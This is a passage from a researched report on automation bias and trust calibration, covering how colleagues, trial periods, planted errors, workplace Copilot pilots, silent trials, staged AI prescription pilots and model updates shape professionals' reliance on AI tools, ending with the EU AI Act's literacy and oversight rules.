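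Communities also spread exaggerations. One developer read that a tool called Tabnine had written 20 to 30% of the code in a file, expected similar results, found that it mostly completed single lines, and stopped using it. The post first led to too much trust and then perhaps to too little, because a tool that completes lines well can still be useful. (A bad first experience of one's own can have the same effect.)

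Practical obstacles make the more careful posts rarer. One developer stayed up until about seven in the morning preparing a video about Copilot in a complicated project. Others complained that posts often left out the settings and other details needed to reproduce a result. Readers probably see more screenshots of clever suggestions than careful accounts, because screenshots take much less time to post.

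Cheng and colleagues then showed 11 developers mock-ups of a version of Copilot that displayed how many other users had accepted, edited or rejected a suggestion. One developer said that after seeing that 578 others had come across the same code, they would use it too. Another objected that other people's acceptance was irrelevant to their own project, where a bug would mean complete failure, and wanted to know "how close is their problem to mine". A doctor in the TREWS interviews similarly wanted to know whether the system's test patients resembled their own.

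Acceptance figures are also ambiguous. One developer often rejected suggestions because they were experimenting, and people who accept code may not have checked it. The study recorded what developers said about their trust but didn't measure whether they accepted more good code or less bad code after reading other people's posts.

### A colleague's opinion on a single case

Several birdwatchers asked more experienced people about a particular identification. This differs from a general recommendation of the app because someone who looks at the same bird can catch a mistake that a user relying on the app's reputation would miss.

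*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested second opinions on crowdworkers, who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model also judged every review and was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, one group saw only the AI's judgement. The others also saw a peer's judgement. The researchers chose peers who agreed with the AI often, about half the time or rarely.

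| Peer shown | Agreed with the AI | Disagreements in 20 reviews | Minimum number where the AI was right | Fall in over-reliance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | About 5 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.31 |
| Low agreement | 30% | 14 | 9 | 0.44 |

Seeing a peer's opinion made participants more sceptical of the AI in general, but not much better at choosing when to doubt it. They accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. They took longer, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. The table helps to explain why. The AI was wrong on only five reviews, so a peer who disagreed with it 14 times must have contradicted correct advice at least nine times.

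In a second experiment, with 516 people, the effects were similar when the researchers told participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. In a third, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who did so at least once over-relied on the AI less without under-relying on it more, but only if the peer usually agreed with the AI. Because these participants chose to ask, they may already have been more careful than the others.

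The results may not carry over to professionals. Each review had at least 280 words, yet the median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would have meant reading about 1,900 words a minute, several times faster than most people read. Many participants must have skimmed the reviews, which would make them more dependent on the AI and the peer than a doctor who examines the patient. The experiments also varied only opinions on individual cases, so they don't show how a colleague's recommendation of the tool before first use would affect reliance.

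### Seeing colleagues check, or not check

People also learn from what their colleagues do. If everyone in an office pastes an AI tool's answers into reports without reading them, a newcomer may conclude that checking is unnecessary. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, explores this possibility in a computer simulation of 400 people who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked or verify it. Each simulated person tends to choose the option that seems most worthwhile. When they can see what their colleagues do, the value of accepting an answer unchecked becomes

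$$U_{\text{accept}} = \text{trust in the AI} - \text{cost of using it} + s \times \text{share of colleagues who accepted unchecked}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the social pull. For hard tasks and a poor AI, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of answers that people checked from 29% to 0.2%. Over-reliance, scored from 0 to 1 according to how wrong the unchecked answers were, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The AI was no worse and the people were no less capable.

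Biswas then fixed $s$ at 0.3 and tried three remedies. Regret in the table is the value people lose by not making the best choice.

| | Answers checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' unchecked use is visible | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking also takes less effort | 12% | 0.24 |
| The social pull is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
| Colleagues' checking is visible too | 100% | 0.07 |

The simulation contains no human data, and part of the result follows from the formula's assumption that people copy unchecked use. The success of visible checking also depends on a generous setting for its influence on people, which was 1.0, more than three times that of unchecked use. With weaker settings, the recovery was only partial.

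When well-connected people in the simulation shared their experiences with the AI, their initial enthusiasm made little difference to the group's average trust, because everyone's experiences came from the same AI and similar tasks. When they shared opinions instead, enthusiasts raised average trust from 0.53 to 0.55, while sceptics lowered it to 0.46 and reduced over-reliance from 0.30 to 0.27. The effect is small, but it suggests that a hospital should not automatically pick the tool's biggest fan as its champion. Doctors who show colleagues how they checked alerts, and which alerts turned out to be wrong, give them something they can use with their own patients.

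## What can a trial period reveal, and what does it hide?

A trial period gives professionals their own experience of a tool, so they don't have to rely on a vendor's or a colleague's. The stroke therapists wanted one for this reason, and the developers who used GitHub Copilot had in effect run their own trials. But a trial is a small sample of the tool's work. Users may encounter few of its errors and may not notice the ones they do.

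### How many cases does it take to meet an error?

Suppose a tool errs in 5% of cases, at random. It gets any one case right with a probability of 0.95, and 20 cases in a row with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. More than a third of the people who try it on 20 cases will therefore see a perfect tool. For an error rate $p$ and a trial of $n$ cases,

$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1-p)^n$$

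To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, a user needs this probability to be 5% or less, which gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If an error occurs in 1% of cases, a user needs 299 cases to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. A doctor who uses the tool on 15 patients a day would need about four working weeks to reach that number.

This assumes that the user recognises every error. A radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear may not hear about the missed tumour for a year, if ever. The table compares a user who notices every error with one who notices a quarter of them.

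| Tool's error rate | Notices every error: chance of seeing none in 20 cases | Cases needed | Notices a quarter: chance of seeing none in 20 cases | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 | 36% | 59 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 78% | 239 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 95% | 1,197 |

A tool that is wrong in one case in five looks as reliable to the less observant user as a tool that is wrong in one case in twenty looks to the more observant user.

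Chance also leads people who notice every error to disagree about the same tool. If 100 doctors each try the tool with the 5% error rate on 20 cases, about 36 will see no errors, 38 will see one, and 26 will see two or more and may conclude that it fails at least a tenth of the time. One error shows a doctor only that the tool can fail, which the vendor could have told them. But if the doctors combine their results, they will have 2,000 cases and about 100 errors, which is enough to start looking for the kinds of case where the tool fails.

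### When a tool starts well

A lucky start might also change how people treat the tool afterwards. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

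| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high.

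The AI made no errors in the first ten mammograms for any of the radiologists, so we can't tell whether that perfect start made any difference. Testing this would require a second group that met errors among the first ten. As in the trial with AI-trained doctors, the gap between the columns probably also includes the benefit of correct suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) counts simulated reading experiments as a "signal" that needs further testing.

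A trial with randomly chosen cases would rarely start this well. The system was right on 70% of the second set of mammograms, and a tool with that accuracy gets ten random cases right in a row less than 3% of the time.

Experience protected radiologists better in another study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the "unremarkable" rating in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers gave it in 63% both times. Each group's figures come from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a small effect on the experts. But the same people read the same scans with and without AI, so this study isolates the effect of bad advice better than the mammography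 experiment does.

### Errors first or errors last

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, did vary when the errors came. They analysed results from 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology at university for at least a year. The others knew little or nothing about insects. Everyone reviewed the same 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a name supposedly supplied by an AI system. Nineteen of the names were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the right answers first, and half saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system after every five pictures.

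The order made no significant difference to the novices' trust. They trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't recognise its mistakes without an answer key.

The order of right and wrong answers strongly affected how much people who knew insects trusted the system. Those who saw right answers first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this change in their own words. Of the 27 who saw errors first, only eight said their trust had risen, and 11 said they had never trusted the system. One had noticed it improve but by then found its earlier mistakes "too scandalous". Both groups saw the same 40 answers, but those who saw right answers first gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy at the end.

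Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression lets experts adjust their trust, while a bad one leaves them distrustful. This may overstate the benefit of a good first impression, since the system was wrong more than half the time and lasting distrust was reasonable. The experiment also measured trust, not decisions. Real tools don't make all their mistakes in one block, but a short trial can still show mostly successes or mostly failures. In the experiment, an expert who stopped after the first 19 pictures would have seen either 19 successes or 19 failures.

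### Feedback doesn't stop trust from swinging

One remedy for unnoticed errors is to tell users the right answer after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) did this in *Adjust for Trust* with 20 doctors recruited online. Each doctor diagnosed 30 written cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI assistant that also gave its level of confidence. The assistant was right 71% of the time, and the doctors were right 74% of the time on their own. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant.

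The ratings were closely linked to what the doctors did on the next case. The figures below cover only cases where the doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the assistant's.

| | At the extreme level of trust | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (high trust) | 26% | 8% |
| Right advice rejected (low trust) | 68% | 40% |

The assistant worked the same way throughout the session, so changes in a doctor's trust were probably due in large part to luck. An assistant that is right 71% of the time has an 18% chance of getting the next five cases right. A doctor may start routine work trusting the tool too much if the trial ended after such a run, or too little if it ended after a bad one.

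Differences between doctors may explain some of the pattern, since a doctor who trusts the assistant throughout may also accept more of its advice. The 26% and 8% are also rough estimates, because at most about 170 cases had wrong advice.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant adapt to the trust ratings. When trust was above 8 out of 10, it added reasons why its advice might be wrong, which cut over-reliance at those moments by 10 to 23% across experiments with doctors and lay people. When trust was below 5, it added reasons in support of its advice, which cut under-reliance by 13 to 31%. Giving doctors supporting reasons on every case made their decisions less accurate. The ratings were necessary because the researchers couldn't predict high and low trust well from behaviour alone. An organiser could do something similar by asking users to rate their trust after each case and prompting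 those with extreme ratings to look again.

### A week with a tool that predicts earnings

Laboratory sessions last about an hour. For *Missing Pieces* (2024), Chen, Sadeh and colleagues ran a longer trial with people who drive or deliver for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. Fifty-one drivers in four American cities started the trial and were asked to use a tool on seven days within two weeks. The tool estimated what they could earn in each hour of the week and recommended when to work. They were free to ignore the recommendations.

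These drivers got some feedback because they knew what they had earned. On days when their earnings seemed at least as high as the estimate, they reported more trust in the tool and were more likely to keep using it at least as much, even after the analysis accounted for trust.

But a day's earnings are a poor test of an estimate. The tool gave averages of what drivers had earned at the same hour in the past, so even a good estimate would be too high on a slow day. Drivers reported earning about what the tool had estimated 49% of the time, more 23% of the time and less 28% of the time. The misses were split fairly evenly, which suggests the estimates were reasonable overall. Drivers who ignored the recommended hours also never found out what those hours would have paid. Many professionals are in the same position. A manager who rejects an AI tool's hiring advice, for example, doesn't see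 how the candidate it recommended would have done.

Three of the seven drivers interviewed said that the first day or two had influenced how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the trial. In the survey, drivers whose first day had met the estimate finished with trust of about 3.9 out of 5, against 3.4 for the others, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.13).

Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, and the share who stayed depended on how the tool presented its estimates. Drivers who saw a range of possible earnings trusted the tool more at the start than those who saw a single figure, but dropout was high in both groups. More drivers stayed when the tool gave daily totals or worded its range more cautiously, although they reported less trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that in the two groups with high dropout, drivers who lost trust may have left instead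 of giving low ratings. An employer that surveys only the staff who finish a trial will also miss people who lost trust and stopped.

### Does it help to plant errors?

If errors are too rare to appear in a short trial, the organiser can add some deliberately. The best evidence that this works comes from *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), a study in which 88 engineering students learned to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and diagnose faults themselves. The students then worked with an automated aid that diagnosed faults for them. They could check each diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, and the researchers warned all of them that the aid was imperfect and told them to always check.

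For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early error | 6 of 22 accepted the final wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 | 20% |
| Early error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 5% |

Among people who had all received the same warning, one early error cut later over-reliance by about three-quarters. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students significantly more likely to accept the wrong one that followed, which counts against the idea that trust builds up until people stop checking.

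The students' trust fell after the early error and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly even after it recovered. Over the two-hour session they looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had seen no early error, and spent no more time on each fault. This is close to what onboarding should achieve. A person who checks a diagnosis can still accept it when it is right, so more checking need not mean more under-reliance.

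Even students who checked the readings sometimes missed the error. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Because these students had opened the readings, they would have appeared careful in a usage log.

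Planted errors also seem to teach people only about the kind of error they have met. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a similar simulation with 24 students, one of whom was later excluded. During training, one group used an aid that failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults, while the other group was only told that such failures could happen. When the aid later missed a new fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures. The gap had almost gone by the next fault the aid missed, because most of the warned students had learned from the first.

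The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had practised with missed alarms had learned to watch for them but not to question a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues consider this sensible because an aid may be good at one function and bad at another. So a trial of a scan-reading tool should include missed tumours as well as false alarms, and a trial of a chatbot should include important omissions as well as false statements.

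### When users have no way to check

Crowdworkers who judged hotel reviews did not benefit from a similar exercise. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju asked 234 people to decide whether reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI system that highlighted the words behind its verdict. Participants judged ten reviews, completed eight exercises, then judged ten more reviews. The AI was right about eight reviews in each set of ten. In the exercises, most participants "debugged" the AI by saying whether its verdict was right and correcting its highlights, then learned the answers. A comparison group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

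| People who did the debugging exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice (RAIR) | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 0.64 | 0.61 |

After the debugging exercises, people followed less of the AI's good advice and were no better at rejecting its bad advice. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people underestimate it. The exercises did make it look worse than it was, since half of its verdicts in them were wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task. But participants already thought it was right on only about six reviews in ten before the exercises, and their estimates hardly changed. The changes in reliance also did not differ significantly between the debugging groups and the comparison group, so tiredness may explain some of the decline in sessions that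 averaged 51 minutes.

The spacecraft study probably came out differently because its participants could check the diagnoses. An engineering student who doubted one could open the readings and find out whether it was right, whereas a crowdworker who doubted a verdict on a hotel review could only reread the review. A planted error reminds people to check if they can, but if they can't, it mainly gives them a reason to doubt everything. Most professionals are between these two groups, because they can check some answers more easily than others. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but can't so easily check its prediction of how a judge will rule.

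Even where checking is possible, planted errors don't eliminate automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The spacecraft results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two of the 44 students who had met an early error still accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

### Can people tell whether a tool is helping them?

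Many trials end by asking users whether the tool saved them time. A trial from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows how wrong their answers can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The study randomised whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

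Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but AI had actually increased it by an average of 19%.

These were experts working on familiar code, and they finished the trial almost as optimistic as they began it. Their mistake is understandable, because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. The researchers could estimate the difference only because they had randomly assigned many tasks to be done with or without AI and recorded the times.

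The slowdown result itself is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker et al., 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
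| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) considers the newer estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The tasks where AI helped most may therefore be missing. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. An employer would face the same difficulty running a fair trial of a tool that its staff already liked.

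Developers may be better at judging where AI helps than how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates that AI cut task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. They made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI.

By 2026, people were reporting far larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. It's unclear from the survey whether this reflects good judgment or excessive caution.

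The tools have almost certainly improved. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants all worked on speeding up the same program with one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises another METR assessment, which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance. People who report large gains today may therefore be right, but the developers' 2025 error shows that a sincere report from an experienced user is weak evidence of how large the gain is.

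Users who measure only their own work during a trial can also miss extra work that the tool creates for colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but that code reviews then took longer and more of the code needed revision.

### What would a useful trial contain?

A hospital could learn much more from a trial by choosing which cases to include. In the earlier example of a hospital's own figures, the tool was right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, and a fifth of all cases were unusual. The table compares a trial on 20 ordinary cases with one on 100 past cases, half of them unusual.

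| | 20 ordinary cases | 100 chosen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 16 | 50 |
| Unusual cases | 4 | 50 |
| Expected errors on routine cases | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Expected errors on unusual cases | 1.6 | 20 |
| Tool's expected accuracy in the trial | 88% | 77.5% |

A doctor who tried the tool on the ordinary cases would see two or three errors on average, and would be unlikely to guess that most of its failures involve unusual cases. The chosen cases would make that pattern hard to miss, but they would also make the tool look worse than it is in daily work, as happened with the AI in the debugging exercise. The hospital should therefore report results separately for routine and unusual cases, and tell doctors how common each kind is. It should draw the cases from its own files.

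Past cases have another advantage, because the hospital may already know how they turned out. Doctors could record their own diagnosis, see the tool's, make a final decision and then learn the right answer. This would show them errors they would otherwise miss and good advice they had rejected.

The hospital could test whether the doctors had learned anything by giving feedback on the first 50 cases and withholding it on the rest until the end. If both halves had the same mix of cases, the second would contain about 11 AI errors, too few to assess one doctor. If a doctor accepted 40% of the wrong advice, the margin of error would be about 29 points either way. For ten doctors together, it would be about 9 points, or somewhat more because they would all face the same 11 errors.

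To measure time saved, the hospital would have to randomly choose which cases a doctor handles with the tool, as METR did, and time the work instead of relying on a questionnaire. It should also count the time anyone else spends checking the doctor's work.

At five minutes a case, such a trial with 100 cases would take each doctor more than eight hours. It also works only where someone can establish the right answer. Doctors who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than they will six months later. The spacecraft students kept checking after an early error, but the experiment followed them for only two hours. Every few months, a hospital could give its doctors a few past cases with known errors, away from live patients, to see whether they still catch the errors.

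## Do workplace pilots and training rules check for appropriate trust?

Giving staff a few past cases with known errors is a direct way to find out whether they trust a tool too much. The large workplace pilots reported in 2025 and 2026 mostly measured instead how many people used the tool, whether they liked it, and how much time they thought it saved.

### What the Copilot trials counted

The British government ran one of the largest of these pilots, testing Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 government employees in the last three months of 2024. Copilot is an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word and Outlook, where it drafts emails and summarises meetings. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the trial and reports findings on adoption, time savings, benefits and user feedback. According to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot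 is a timesaver*, participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, 82% would not want to go back to working without Copilot, and satisfaction averaged 7.7 out of 10.

An official who forwards a meeting summary without noticing a mistake in it may report the same satisfaction as one who caught the mistake. The 26 minutes are also the users' own estimate, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

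Measuring time saved can reward over-reliance. For example, an official might need 10 minutes to write a summary, or 2 minutes to produce one with an AI tool and 5 to check it against the original. At five summaries a day, an official who checks them all saves 15 minutes, and one who checks none saves 40. If one summary in ten contains a serious mistake, the official who never checks sends one out every other day on average. A manager who judges the pilot by time saved would tell everyone else to skip the checks too.

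The Department for Work and Pensions ran a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 3,549 staff in central office roles. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports that staff saved 19 minutes a day on average and that 73% said the quality of their work had improved. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* (2026) lists the evaluation's acknowledged weaknesses: the department didn't allocate licences at random, relied on users' own reports and had no data from before the trial. Someone who trusts Copilot too much would probably also rate its work highly, so the 73% figure doesn't show whether quality rose.

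According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *An evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 trial* (2026), the research was meant to inform decisions on investment, training and policy. For training, a list of mistakes that staff missed would have been more useful than any of these averages.

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 licences in the cross-government trial and wrote its own evaluation. It examined risks as well as benefits and tried to identify which groups of users gain most (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Resultsense (2025) reports that 72% of users were satisfied, but that quality problems in slides and data analysis took extra work to correct. The evaluation found no conclusive evidence that saving time had made the department more productive.

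Results broken down by type of task help users decide what to check, so they can review Copilot's data analysis more carefully than its emails. But corrections record only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so measuring over-reliance requires finding the ones that users missed.

### A pilot that checked the work

A clinical pilot in Nairobi came closer to measuring over-reliance because independent physicians rated visits for errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool based on a language model that alerts clinicians to possible mistakes during a patient's visit. The study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The clinics had also actively encouraged them to use it, which the paper considers necessary for the result.

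The ratings cover errors from every cause, including any that clinicians made because of a wrong alert, so the study is good evidence that the tool prevented more errors than it caused. To find out how many it caused, researchers would have to grade the alerts and check what clinicians did after the wrong ones.

| Pilot | Size | Main measures | Could it detect over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government Copilot trial | 20,000 employees | Adoption, time saved, satisfaction | No |
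| Work and Pensions | 3,549 staff | Users' reports of time, quality and job satisfaction | No |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | Satisfaction, time saved, quality problems by task | Only if someone noticed the error |
| Nairobi clinics | 39,849 visits | Errors found by independent physicians | Only combined with the tool's benefits |

The Copilot trials could have measured it with a modest addition. An evaluator could compare 200 finished meeting summaries with their recordings and Copilot's first drafts. If 30 drafts contained an important mistake and 12 of those mistakes remained in the finished summaries, the over-reliance rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The evaluator could also count the correct passages that people had deleted or made wrong, as a rough measure of under-reliance.

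### Silent trials

A hospital can test a tool on its own patients before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases but the treating clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is due to an obstruction. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial.

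The researchers traced the failure to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After they addressed these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data. If the hospital had skipped the silent trial and quoted the original figure to its doctors, it would have taught them to trust a model that performed at about chance level.

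Clinicians don't see the tool's advice during a silent trial, so the trial can test the tool's accuracy but not whether clinicians over-rely on it. It does record what they decide without the tool, which a hospital can compare with what they decide once the tool is switched on. The invented example below has 1,000 cases in each period.

| Doctors' correct decisions | Silent trial | After launch |
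|---|---|---|
| When the tool is right (900 cases) | 765 (85%) | 860 (96%) |
| When the tool is wrong (100 cases) | 85 (85%) | 60 (60%) |
| All 1,000 cases | 850 | 920 |

The launch was a success overall, but doctors now get 25 more cases wrong when the tool misleads them. An evaluation that reported only the bottom row would leave this out. Those cases are the best material for the hospital's next round of onboarding, especially if many of them are similar.

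This comparison doesn't require doctors to answer before they see the advice, as many laboratory experiments do. It does require knowing the right answer to each case and having similar patients in both periods. Randomly choosing which clinics switch the tool on first would help account for differences in patients between the periods, because the clinics still in the silent phase would show how decisions were changing without the tool.

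### Pilots that loosen in stages

In a Utah pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

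This is a sensible way to limit harm while evidence accumulates, although 500 patients are not many for finding rare mistakes. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 63% chance of at least one among the first 100 patients, and at least one is almost certain among the first 500. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chances are only 10% for 100 patients and 39% for 500. After that, physicians have to find any remaining mistakes through the weekly sample. If the system treats 200 patients a week and makes a serious mistake with one in 100, a physician who checks 20 patients a week would see about one mistake every five weeks.

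An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review its output immediately for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. A separate threshold for each class is safer, because a system that handles blood pressure drugs well may still handle antidepressants poorly.

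Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

High agreement can mean that the system is usually right, or that reviewers have stopped looking closely. Automation bias is a concern when a physician approves dozens of sound renewals in a row. It would help to have physicians decide some cases before they see the system's recommendation, which would test the system. In other cases, the organisers could insert recommendations that they know to be wrong and stop them before they reach a pharmacy, which would test the physicians. The physicians' attention matters even more in the last stage, where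 they check only about one case for every ten they don't.

### When an update makes users' knowledge wrong

Even a pilot that measured reliance perfectly would cover only one version of a tool. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update that makes an AI system more accurate can make the people using it less accurate. Users learn from experience where a system fails. If the new version fails in different cases, they accept its new mistakes and keep rejecting advice that is now right.

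In this invented example, a user has learned that the old version fails on unusual cases. They accept its advice on routine cases and handle the 20 unusual ones alone, getting 17 right.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right on routine cases (of 80) | 80 | 72 |
| Tool right on unusual cases (of 20) | 0 | 18 |
| Tool's accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| User's correct decisions with the same habit (of 100) | 97 | 89 |

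The tool's accuracy rose by ten points, but the user's fell by eight. A lesson on the new version would recover little of that loss. A user who now accepts all the advice makes 90 correct decisions, and can do better only by finding the eight routine cases where the tool is wrong. The old version made twice as many mistakes, but the user could predict when they would occur.

Bansal and colleagues propose measuring how compatible an update is with what users have learned:

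$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

In the example this is 72 out of 80, or 90%. The researchers retrained models on three high-stakes tasks and found that standard methods did not produce compatible updates. They also proposed a training method that penalises new errors more heavily, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

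A hospital or law firm usually has no say in how a vendor trains its model, but it can keep a set of past cases and run them through every new version. Staff most need to hear about the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The list is short, and a notice that the model is "now more accurate" would not reveal these errors.

Official advice on updates is more general. *AI literacy*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German agency that oversees telecoms, energy networks and now AI, recommends refresher training when systems or their uses change. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices get some future updates approved in advance under a predetermined change control plan. The plan controls how the manufacturer changes and tests the device. It doesn't show whether doctors have adjusted to the change,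 and they can still make mistakes with a device that passes all its tests.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules on preparing people to use AI. Three of its articles are relevant to onboarding. They apply to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them at work.

| | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
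|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Enable overseers to understand and override the system and stay aware of automation bias | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent, trained overseers and monitor the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |

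Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. The new text adds that organisations don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers said a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden on smaller firms in particular.

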